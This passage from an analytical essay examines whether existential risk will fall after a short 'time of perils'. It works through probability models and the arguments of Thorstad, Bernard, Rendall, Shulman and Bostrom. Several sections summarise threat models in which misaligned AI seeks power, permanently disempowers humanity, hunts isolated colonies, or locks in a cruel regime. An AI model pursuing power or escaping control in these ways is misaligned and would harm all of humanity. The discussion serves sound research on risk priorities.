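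The risk might also decline gradually. If it starts at 20 per cent and halves every century, humanity has a 65 per cent chance of never going extinct, because the later risks add up to so little. Suppose instead that it declines much more slowly, from 20 per cent in the first century to 10 per cent in the second, 2 per cent in the tenth and 0.2 per cent in the hundredth. Extinction is then certain eventually, but humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting a million years. It can expect to survive for about 1,700 centuries within that period, and cutting the first century's risk by a tenth would add about 43 more. Reducing the risk early would therefore be very valuable even if the danger had no clear end. But most of this value would disappear if the decline stopped and the risk stayed at 1 per cent.

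Uncertainty provides a third reply, and I find no need for it to show that the danger will probably end.

 

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent per century after the window, and a 95 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent per century forever. The safe future is worth 9,999 centuries and the dangerous one is worth four. The future after the window is therefore worth, on average, 0.05 × 9,999 + 0.95 × 4, or about 504 centuries. Cutting the risk of a fifty-year window by a tenth is then worth about 5.3 centuries, roughly a hundred times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to last.

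Averaging the two risks first would be a mistake, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. The average is 19 per cent per century, and a constant risk at that level would make the future worth only 4.3 centuries. But if humanity were still alive ten centuries after the window, the same person should raise their credence in the safe view from 5 to 33 per cent, and after twenty centuries to 82 per cent. Most of the very long futures are ones in which the risk turned out to be low.

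*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, applies similar reasoning to a constant risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. A constant risk of 0.018 per cent a year gives the same expectation, and it is much closer to the lower figure. The longer expected future makes it more valuable to remove a fixed number of percentage points, but not to make a proportional cut, which in the Simple Model is worth fv at any constant risk. The value of a proportional cut depends instead on the chance that the risk will fall.

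The figure of 504 centuries also depends on the present danger being the same on both views. Someone might think that if humanity is capable of becoming safe, it is probably in little danger already. If so, there is little risk to remove in the cases where the future is long, so reducing risk is worth much less.

Thorstad's confidence seems to have changed. In the abstract of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis probably false, but in the later version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Someone could hold either view and still give the hypothesis well over a 5 per cent chance of being true, and at that level the safe future dominates the calculation.

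### Letting a small chance decide

With these numbers, the safe future contributes as much as the dangerous one even at a credence of one in 2,500. At one in 100,000, it contributes only a tenth of a century. But if the post-window risk might be one in a billion per century, the same credence in that possibility contributes 10,000 centuries. However small the credence, a large enough future can make up for it. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough benefit to a certain and substantial one.

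In a well-known example, Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which gives 10^16 future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives on average. Thorstad replies that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. People alive today can do little about the risk in most of those centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of humanity lasting that long requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century.

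*Extinction risk and longtermism* denies that the argument needs tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low. This is compatible with Thorstad's calculation of how far the risk would have to fall. Someone who gives 5 per cent credence to the risk falling well below two in a million should give humanity nearly a 5 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, even without believing that the risk will fall that far.

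*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger. In *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard of the research group Rethink Priorities examines how much credence that possibility deserves. In the version of the argument he considers, AI is the main danger now, but AI that shares human values ("aligned" AI) would remove nearly all existential risk and make a vast and valuable future possible. He divides the argument into four claims and 18 premises.

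| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 1. AI systems that plan, pursue goals and understand their strategic position will become possible and affordable. 2. There will be strong incentives to use them. 3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones. 4. Some misaligned systems will go into use and seek power. 5. Some of these will permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are substantial but will not destroy humanity first. |
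| Aligned AI will bring the risk down and keep it down | 7. It will be able to solve the other existential risks. 8. It will also remove the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It will stay aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors will never control AI that does what its controllers intend. 11. No unknown danger will appear. |
| The future will be long, large and good | 12. Aligned AI will produce a great deal of value. 13. Human lives, or those of humanity's descendants, will be good. 14. Animals' lives will not be too bad. 15. Digital minds will matter morally, and their lives will not be too bad. 16. Humanity will not meet aliens. |
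| Morality makes this future overwhelmingly important | 17. The value of the world is the sum of the value in it. 18. Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones. |

Bernard takes the first five premises from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and raises doubts about all 18. On the seventh, he distinguishes reducing a risk from virtually eliminating it. An AI might predict a supervolcano without being able to stop it, and war between great powers could be even harder to prevent. On the eighth, he asks how much freedom people would have to give up for protection. The tenth could fail even if the people who control AI mean no harm, because they may not want to settle space. On the premises about value, he points to falling birth rates, the possible spread of farmed and wild animal suffering beyond Earth, and the economic pressure to exploit digital minds if they have no rights.

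Whether the last premise holds depends on how people discount the future. If they discount it at a constant yearly rate, however low, lives in the very distant future count for almost nothing. But if every future life counts for 1 per cent of a present one, whenever it is lived, a large enough future is still immensely valuable.

As an illustration, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.00038 per cent. At 75 per cent each, it is 0.56 per cent. He concludes that a low credence in this version of the argument is reasonable. Anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable basing a decision on a probability below 1 per cent, and might have to accept a fanatical decision theory. Under theories that are risk-averse or discount small probabilities, the size of the future would matter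 much less.

He also warns against taking the figures seriously. Almost any prediction looks unlikely once someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a middling probability, which Bernard calls the multiple stage fallacy. The premises are also not independent, since an AI able to solve the other existential risks would probably also be able to stop a misaligned rival. Some premises may be unnecessary, and humanity might become safe without AI. Bernard describes the list as a brainstorming exercise and declines to give his own credences.

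The result is also very sensitive to the figure chosen. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true is 15 per cent. Only the five premises in the second row concern whether the risk will fall and stay low. If each of these has an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is still 3 per cent. Using that chance in the earlier calculation, with a post-window risk of 0.01 per cent, gives the future beyond the window a value of about 316 centuries. The other premises still matter because they affect how valuable those centuries would be and how much they should count.

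Any one donor also has only a tiny chance of making the difference, but this small probability is less troubling because donors can combine their efforts. If a million donors each have a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, together they have about a one in a thousand chance, and a government could sensibly pay for the whole programme. Combining efforts does not reduce the doubt about whether the danger will end, because all the donors are right or wrong about that together. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century forever, a programme that cuts the next fifty years' risk by a tenth gains humanity five years on average, however many people contribute to it.

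## What could make the danger end?

Anyone who expects the danger to end has to explain why technology will stop adding to it. Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that later technology will probably be more powerful, so if new technology makes the risk high now, we should expect the risk to rise. For it to fall, something has to bring dangerous technology under control faster than people invent more of it.

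Thorstad examines greater wisdom, growing wealth and settlements in space as possible causes of lasting safety. He leaves aside a fourth, advanced AI, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Other writers have added cheap defences against particular weapons. Whatever the cause, it would have to cut a risk of 20 per cent per century 200-fold to reach 0.1 per cent, and 2,000-fold to reach 0.01 per cent. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad says that the highest estimates of the value of survival often assume that risk will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay that low for a million years or more.

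### Wisdom and institutions

Sagan and Ord both think that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and they hope that wisdom will catch up. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young. Growing up would mean acquiring what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience and unity. Humanity could acquire them even if the average person's character stayed the same. For example, a country could become more patient by appointing a commissioner to defend the interests of future generations.

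Thorstad mainly objects that this account has too little detail. Neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would become so much wiser, or how wisdom would reduce the risk so far and so fast. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad thinks that hope is reasonable, but that such familiar trends are much too weak to end the danger.

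Thorstad tries to estimate how much unity could reduce the risk. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm an existential catastrophe would do, whereas a united humanity would count the harm to everyone. He writes that many countries have at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so unity could make preventing a catastrophe at most twenty times as important to them. Even a twentyfold cut would only reduce a risk of 20 per cent per century to 1 per cent.

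The limit of twenty is less firm than it looks. Only India and China have more than 5 per cent of the world's people. The United States has about 4 per cent, which gives a factor of about 24, and Britain has less than 1 per cent, which gives a factor of more than a hundred.

People who care twenty times as much also won't necessarily be twenty times as safe. Suppose a government spends on safety until the next billion dollars would prevent less than a billion dollars' worth of harm. If every billion removes the same share of the remaining risk, a government with twenty times as much at stake will stop when the risk is one-twentieth of what the first government would accept. If the risk is instead inversely proportional to total spending, it will stop at a little over a fifth.

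Thorstad's calculation also omits one benefit of unity. Governments build nuclear weapons largely because they fear other governments, and a united humanity would have much less reason to keep them. It would still face terrorists who can make pathogens and machines that nobody controls. Both worry Ord more than nuclear war does.

The obstacle to patience is different. Politicians neglect future generations because elections come every few years and unborn people can't vote. Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can help, and that such reforms have already led some governments to take climate change more seriously. But he doubts that mostly impatient people would create institutions that demanded great sacrifices for the far future, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were. He allows that several virtues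 together might achieve what no single one could. For example, if unity cut the risk twentyfold and patience cut the remaining risk tenfold, the risk would fall 200-fold, but nobody has argued in detail for such figures.

Fifty years is long enough to create important institutions. Governments founded the United Nations and agreed the first treaties limiting nuclear weapons within thirty years of the first atomic bomb. Keeping such institutions effective for thousands of centuries is much harder, and even rare lapses would matter. Suppose a wise civilisation reduced its risk to zero, but had a 1 per cent chance each century of a lapse that raised the risk for that century to 20 per cent. Its risk would then average 0.2 per cent per century, twice the 0.1 per cent left by a 200-fold cut from 20 per cent.

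### Settling other planets

Settlements on other planets could protect humanity even if people became no wiser. If each settlement could survive without the others, a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would not end humanity. For this reason, Sagan thought a civilisation had to become spacefaring to survive, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that space settlement is humanity's only real prospect of long-term survival.

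Thorstad agrees that settling other planets would help against natural disasters, since asteroids are extremely unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters make up very little of the total existential risk. Even if settlement also removed the existential risk from climate change, which Ord puts at one in 1,000 this century, his estimate of total risk would fall only from 16.7 per cent to about 16.6 per cent.

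Most of the remaining risk comes from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, which could travel between planets. Thorstad thinks a machine able to control all life on Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to a neighbouring planet. Ćirković replies that a civilisation spread over many light years would have years to prepare for an approaching threat, because nothing travels faster than light. Thorstad accepts this but expects spreading that far to take many millennia, which is too late for anyone whose argument requires the dangerous period to be short.

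In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall answers Thorstad by arguing that humanity could have a long future even if most settlements perished. He thinks distance would make war between planets difficult and leave them little reason to fight. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, he suggests, because they have so little to do with each other.

Information is a greater problem for Rendall, because a hostile AI or a destructive ideology could spread by radio. Ord thinks that misaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Rendall replies that a signal can do harm only if somebody receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, to get away from its civilisation, and some might cut off all contact in order to preserve humanity. A few might use advanced AI to block messages from outside. Others might give up modern technology,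 or lose it in a disaster, and live in Neolithic conditions.

Readers of the post objected that a hostile AI could send an automated probe, which is far easier than sending colonists and does not require anyone to receive a signal. A present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto, and a colony there would be easier to destroy than Earth, because people can survive on Earth without machines. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down people who had withdrawn from contact, and that defenders who could see a probe coming would probably have the advantage.

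The reply about motives is weaker than the one about defence. If misaligned AI is an existential threat, it must have some reason to kill even the most isolated people on Earth, such as wanting every available resource for computing. The same reason would lead it to attack people on Pluto. Rendall's settlements without modern technology are also a poor refuge, as he partly concedes, because they could not detect an attack. They would also have to be on much more Earth-like planets around other stars, since people anywhere in this solar system except Earth need machines to supply air.

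More settlements might also mean more places where somebody could invent a weapon that destroys them all. One reader gave the example of vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it reached. If each settlement had a one in 100,000 chance per century of causing such a disaster, a thousand settlements would face a combined risk of about 1 per cent per century. David Mathers, another participant in these discussions, guesses that the total risk would fall below one in 100,000 per century once there were about sixty settlements with plans to expand, and would be much lower with a thousand. The two estimates differ on whether any weapon could reach every settlement, which nobody knows.

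The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks space settlement would make humanity less safe even without such a weapon. According to The Space Review, his book *Dark Skies* puts settlement in the same category of threat as nuclear war and argues that people should not attempt it at all, or at least not for several centuries. He fears that colonies would fight with hydrogen bombs and perhaps giant lasers. Lasers may be less of a threat than he suggests, since one reader of Rendall's post cites an estimate that they would be effective against a target that can react only up to about one light-second away, which is less than the distance to the Moon. Christopher Lankhof argues in *Security Among The Stars* that settlement done properly could greatly improve security at a manageable cost, and he wants people who worry about existential risk to influence it while it is still at an early stage.

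A self-sufficient colony within fifty years seems unlikely, because it would need to make everything its people depend on, including the machines that keep them alive. A colony that still needed supplies from Earth could be useful sooner. If its stores outlasted a pandemic or a nuclear winter, its people could return and rebuild. Such a colony would reduce the risk from disasters that end by themselves, but a hostile machine might still control Earth when the stores ran out.

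### Advanced AI

AI systems that shared human values could watch for new pathogens, design defences against them and stop hostile AI. In a stronger version of the idea, a single authority uses such systems to enforce its rules everywhere. Bostrom calls an authority with no rivals a singleton.

A singleton could in principle provide the permanence that human institutions lack. Parliaments and armies change as their members die and people with different opinions replace them. Software does not age, and its operators can compare copies to check whether it has changed. An AI that enforced a ban on biological weapons might therefore keep doing so long after everyone who signed the ban had died.

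In a second reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall agrees that a benign singleton would have to suppress the other dangers permanently. He thinks this probably won't happen, but is not wildly improbable. He gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that a singleton, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he chose 5 per cent, he said it was a subjective judgement and that he was fairly confident 0.5 per cent would be too low.

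AI is also among the largest sources of the danger. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His reasons include that competition will lead people to build systems powerful enough to do this once they can, and that aligning such systems appears to be technically hard. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that alignment research is far behind the development of more capable systems, and that nobody seems to have a convincing plan for catching up.

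Rendall thinks much of this danger is a transition risk, but surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI would not by itself make humanity safe. Ord puts the total risk this century at one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. Without the AI risk, the other dangers would still carry a risk of about 7.4 per cent per century, and at that rate humanity could expect to last only about twelve more centuries. For humanity to be safe, AI would also have to reduce those other dangers. Rendall points out that superintelligent AI may be impossible, which would remove the threat from it but also any protection it could offer against pathogens.

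In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence would be dangerous even if every AI did what its users wanted. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power it would give people, which would make dangerous technologies easy to create. An obedient system could help a terrorist design a pathogen. Nielsen also argues that much alignment work brings catastrophe closer, because it speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities.

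A single authority could address Nielsen's worry by controlling who had access to powerful AI, but everyone would depend on that authority's good intentions. Forethought describes the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a possible moment of lock-in, when a distribution of power or a set of institutions becomes effectively permanent. If a cruel government held power at that moment, it could use the same systems to prevent any later rebellion. That could be an existential catastrophe even though people would survive.

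Thorstad has also questioned whether AI will become powerful enough to do any of this. One common argument is that AI will improve its own design and each improvement will make the next one faster. Thorstad replies that this growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time. A shorter period of acceleration would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a sharp break. If he is right, AI is less likely to produce an authority with no rivals or to overpower humanity. That would weaken both the hope that AI will end the danger and the case that the present risk is very high.

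The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell quotes Thorstad as calling it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" to suggest that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety. In a comment on the Reflective Altruism post, Chappell calls this reaction a failure of imagination. He claims only that the possibility is credible enough to include in the calculation, not that AI will probably make humanity safe. That seems right, since both sides of the debate about AI risk are willing to imagine very powerful machines. Someone who thinks a machine might defeat every human defence has little reason to be certain that a friendly one could not improve those defences.

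In the faster scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, AI might begin to provide such protection well within fifty years. But powerful AI would make people safe only if someone aligned it, used it to protect people, and stopped anyone from later undoing these measures.

### Cheap defences and stable policy

Carl Shulman has the most optimistic list of reasons to expect safety. He posted it in September 2022 in reply to *The discount rate is not zero*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls it unrealistic to expect the risk to fall to zero. The table lists his seven reasons for expecting the risk to come close to zero, with the main doubt about each.

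| Shulman's reason | Danger it addresses | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people completely from natural disasters | Asteroids, supervolcanoes | The natural risk is already very small |
| Detection, barriers and sterilisation become cheap and universal | Pathogens | Attackers may find ways around them |
| Advanced technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Nuclear war | The war could still kill billions |
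| Cheap local production lets industry regrow after disruption | Permanent collapse | Survivors need working machines and the skill to use them |
| Colonies in space survive local disasters | Disasters confined to one planet | Some threats can travel |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI and many other threats | Misaligned AI, among others | Someone has to align it first |
| AI police enforce the same treaties for billions of years | War with weapons of mass destruction | A bad government could last just as long |

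Defences against disease are the most promising of these for the next fifty years. Sensors could detect an unfamiliar pathogen before many people were ill, filters and protective clothing could stop it from spreading, and sterilising equipment could destroy it in buildings. None of this requires governments to trust one another or anyone to build a new kind of intelligence. Attackers would try to design pathogens that evaded the sensors, and poor countries might have to wait a long time for the equipment. But an attacker would have to reach almost everyone to cause extinction, so to prevent it the defences need only work well enough in a few places for people there to survive and rebuild.

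The protections against nuclear winter and broken supply chains could similarly keep a disaster from becoming permanent, though they would not prevent it. If people in countries outside a nuclear war could grow food with little sunlight and make their own spare parts, civilisation would continue there. These protections might therefore reduce existential risk considerably even if the chance of a terrible war stayed the same.

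Unlike the others, Shulman's last reason does not depend on a particular invention. He argues that the world will probably keep changing until it reaches a stable situation, and will then stay there. Suppose, for example, that in each century there is a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, a 10 per cent chance of reaching permanent safety, and an 80 per cent chance of neither. Eventually either catastrophe or safety will happen, and the chance that it is safety is 10/(10 + 10), or 50 per cent.

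In the earlier calculation, even a 5 per cent chance of lasting safety was enough to account for most of the future's value, so 50 per cent is more than Shulman needs. He thinks the true chance is higher, and argues that his opponents would need to be more than 99 per cent confident that humanity will never reach a stable, safe state. But in the same example, if the chances are spread evenly over each century, humanity has only about a 5 per cent chance of reaching permanent safety in the next fifty years, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an 89 per cent chance of still being in danger.

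The weak point in Shulman's argument is that stability can be good or bad. A world government that ruled by terror might be as hard to remove as one that kept people safe and free. Even if we accept that the world will become stable, we still have to judge which kind of stability is more likely.

Thorstad has a more general objection to assigning probabilities of 1 or 50 per cent to such outcomes. In the 2025 post, he complains that defenders of the time of perils hypothesis often give it a substantial probability without much new evidence, then rely on the enormous value of a safe future to make their case. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his joke example of a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He might give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that a claim combining a high present risk, a rapid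 fall of several orders of magnitude and a million years without relapse should also start with a low probability, until someone provides good evidence for it. If an argument relies on several small probabilities at once, its overall probability is even lower, because they multiply.

Chappell answers that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds Shulman's case for stability fairly plausible and doesn't see why only one side should have to prove its starting point. He also notes that people sensibly insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

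The comparison with Christmas carols is unfair in one respect, because people want to survive and will work at it, whereas nobody is working towards a time of carols. An outcome that most people want and many can help to bring about deserves a higher starting probability than one that nobody wants. But the desire to survive is mainly a reason to expect people to reduce risks to themselves and their children. It is a much weaker reason to expect a 10,000-fold fall in risk that lasts for a million years, and Thorstad is right to ask for more evidence of that. Thorstad has explained that he calls the existing arguments "inconclusive" to let readers decide for themselves how badly they fail, so the milder word need not mean that he has become less sceptical.

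### Which kinds of safety could be permanent?

Most of these protections depend on people maintaining them. A later generation can leave a treaty, abolish a commissioner for the future or stop paying for disease sensors. Better technology does not solve this problem, because an attacker's technology may improve too. Wiser institutions and cheap defences could begin to work within fifty years, but on their own they would keep the risk low only while people maintained them.

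Interstellar distance could protect people permanently because it needs no maintenance. Once independent settlements were many light years apart, no government could bring them back together, and only a weapon able to cross those distances could threaten them all. Enforcement by AI could also be permanent if the system kept its goals and nobody could remove it. Of the causes of permanent safety on these lists, only AI enforcement could plausibly take effect within fifty years, but a mistake in setting it up could also be permanent.

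Temporary protection is still valuable to anyone who expects permanent safety eventually, because it gives humanity more time to get there. In the earlier example, humanity had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of permanent safety in each century. Defences that halved the chance of catastrophe for as long as the danger lasted would raise the chance of eventually reaching safety from 50 to 67 per cent. If the defences lapsed after one century, the chance would rise only to 52.5 per cent. In either case, the chance of reaching permanent safety within fifty years would still be about 5 per cent, because the defences reduce the risk of catastrophe without making permanent safety arrive sooner.

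## Can the dangerous period be given a beginning and an end?

Anyone who says humanity will be safe after fifty years needs to explain what will have changed by then, because otherwise the choice of fifty years is arbitrary.

### Three ways to define the window

The simplest definition uses dates, such as from the first atomic test in July 1945 to 2076. People alive in 2076 would know that humanity had survived, but not whether the danger had ended. If the risk were 10 per cent in every fifty years, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching 2076 but only a 35 per cent chance of surviving 500 years (0.9 to the power of ten). People in 2076 would be in as much danger as people are now, and they might well think that the dangerous period was the next fifty years.

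A second definition, from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses events to mark when a vulnerability begins and ends. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The period of vulnerability would begin when somebody discovered the method. It would end when people could afford protection that kept the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they lost the ability to cause them. If neither happened, the world would be permanently vulnerable.

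Events are easier to connect with danger than dates are, but people may not notice them when they happen. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, models a time of perils that begins when small groups or even individuals become able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. The yearly risk jumps at that point, but people can observe only the attacks that may follow. People can also reach such a point without trying. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of researchers who accidentally made the mousepox virus far more lethal. The end of the period is even harder to recognise, because saying that people have mastered a technology requires a judgement about the remaining risk.

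Clancy looks for signs of such a period in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Participants estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of the world's people within five years, giving separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table shows the average yearly risk that their median answers imply.

| Pathogen | Forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
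|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The experts seem to expect the dangerous period to end around 2050, when the risk from engineered pathogens falls to a seventh of its peak. This would support choosing a period of a few decades. But Clancy calls the evidence weak, because most of the changes are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The experts' figures also rise and fall for non-engineered pathogens, so part of the pattern may come from the way people answer questions about successive dates. Even after the fall, a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent amounts to about 5 per cent per century, though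 most disasters of this size would be far from existential.

The window could also close when the risk falls below a threshold and stays there for a stated time, for example below 0.1 per cent per century for ten centuries. The case for putting survival first depends on such a lasting fall, but this definition is the hardest to apply. In this example, nobody could declare the window closed until a thousand years after the risk had fallen, and they would still be relying on an estimate. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, humanity would have a one in ten chance of lasting 230,000 years, so it would have to survive about that long before survival alone was even modest evidence that the risk was lower.

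A bet proposed to Thorstad in an online discussion shows the difficulty. A reader thought one in 100,000 was far too low a probability for the time of perils hypothesis, and offered odds of 2,000 to 1. Ideally, the reader's estate would pay Thorstad's estate one dollar in 2223, and Thorstad's estate would pay 2,000 dollars about a million years later. Since nobody could arrange this, the reader suggested settling the bet by whether Thorstad changed his mind within ten years.

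A useful claim about fifty years would combine all three definitions by naming the events that should bring the risk below the threshold and forecasting when they will happen. For example, someone might predict that by 2076 every large city will have sensors and filters able to stop an engineered pandemic, and that these will keep the risk from pathogens below 0.01 per cent per century. People in 2076 could check whether the equipment was in place, but they would still have to judge whether it was good enough and whether later generations would maintain it.

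### New inventions could move the window forward

Even if people master every dangerous technology they now know about, they may invent another. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one so far through luck rather than careful policy, and points out that people cannot "un-invent" a technology.

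The history of nuclear physics shows how little warning there might be. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If a bomb could have been made from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks secrecy would have failed, because banning nuclear physics would have made physicists wonder what was so dangerous, and scientists in other countries would have made the discovery independently.

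Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

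"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. That could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom also describes a stronger version about existential catastrophe. He considers it an open question whether the main hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

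The hypothesis undermines any list of events that covers only present technologies. Anyone who says humanity will be safe after dealing with nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI is assuming that the urn holds nothing else as bad. But the hypothesis does not imply that the danger will last forever, because it requires only one black ball.

Nielsen expects people eventually to find "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He says the harm depends partly on the order of discovery. A missile is less dangerous if an effective shield already exists, as is a pathogen if people are already immune. But some recipes might defeat any defence. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds possible in principle but implausible. He thinks self-replicating machines that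 are easy to make and hard to stop are a more realistic worry. The only protection against such recipes might be to stop people from developing them.

Defences can be dangerous too. Full protection against asteroids would require the ability to deflect large ones, but the same technology could steer one towards Earth. *High risk, low reward* reports that leading writers on existential risk think research on deflection is a bad idea for this reason.

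The dangerous period would be hard to end if such inventions kept coming. Suppose that a dangerous new technology arrives at random once every fifty years on average, and that people need fifty years to master each one. The world would then be free of unmastered dangerous technologies only 37 per cent of the time. If people needed only ten years, that would rise to 82 per cent. But if each technology carried a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe before anyone mastered it, the risk would be nearly 10 per cent per century whether mastery took ten years or fifty. To bring it down to 0.1 per cent, such technologies would have to arrive only once every 5,000 years, or people would have to prepare for them so well that each carried very little risk.

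Risks that come from a transition end once the transition is over. If the danger from AI lies in building the first system more capable than people, humanity will face it only once. This is a good reason to expect that danger to pass, but long-term safety also requires that no equally dangerous transition follows.

Bostrom suggests a more general way for the dangerous period to end. If civilisation left the semi-anarchic condition, governments might be able to handle black balls that nobody had yet imagined. Observers could partly check whether this had happened by seeing whether governments caught nearly everyone who tried to make a forbidden weapon, and whether powerful countries accepted decisions that went against them. But he thinks that full protection against weapons anyone could make would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the weapon was invented.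 The deadline for preparing is therefore unknown, because nobody knows when the invention will come.

The mathematician John von Neumann did not expect the problem to end. In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen quotes at length, he argued that the danger comes from technological power itself, and that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. He thought people could be only relatively safe, and would have to keep making small, correct decisions from day to day. He was still fairly hopeful, because humanity had come through similar tests before. His view allows for a very long human future, as long as people keep using good judgement.

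### Danger could fall and then return

The risk might fall as predicted and later rise again. In one future Thorstad considers, existential risk falls 10,000-fold within 200 years and never rises again. In another, it falls just as far but occasionally returns to today's level or worse. He thinks that without superintelligent AI there is little reason to expect the first rather than the second, because new destructive technologies and irresponsible leaders will follow today's.

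Occasional relapses would greatly shorten humanity's expected future. Suppose that after the window the risk is 10 per cent in one century out of every five and 0.1 per cent in the others. The chance of surviving five centuries is 0.999⁴ × 0.9, or 89.6 per cent, the same as under a steady risk of about 2.2 per cent per century. Humanity could then expect to last about 46 centuries, instead of 1,000 if the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent. Cutting the risk of the next fifty years from 10.6 to 9.5 per cent would add about half a century to that expectation, instead of more than ten centuries.

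Making the quiet centuries safer would hardly help. Even if their risk fell to zero, humanity could expect to survive only about 48 centuries. Almost all the danger would come from the bad centuries, so making those rarer or less dangerous would help far more.

Someone living in the fourth quiet century, after nearly 400 years of safety, might reasonably believe that the dangerous period had ended long ago. A threshold definition therefore needs to require that risk stay below the threshold for a minimum time. Ten centuries would be long enough to reveal the pattern in this example, but not if the bad century came once in every fifty. Setting the minimum requires a guess about how often danger returns.

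Thorstad prefers to combine several doubts about putting existential risk first, and he does not think any one of them has to refute the case alone. Each might reduce the estimated value of work on existential risk by a few orders of magnitude. One doubt is that the danger may recur, and another is that the future may not be good.

### Is it suspicious to live at the decisive moment?

People have thought their own time was decisive before. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a statesman who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states in the third century BC because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but its dynasty fell about fifteen years later. Li Si was right that his ruler had a great opportunity, but he could not know how it compared with opportunities thousands of years later. MacAskill uses the example to show that people see the importance of events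 around them much more easily than the importance of distant ones.

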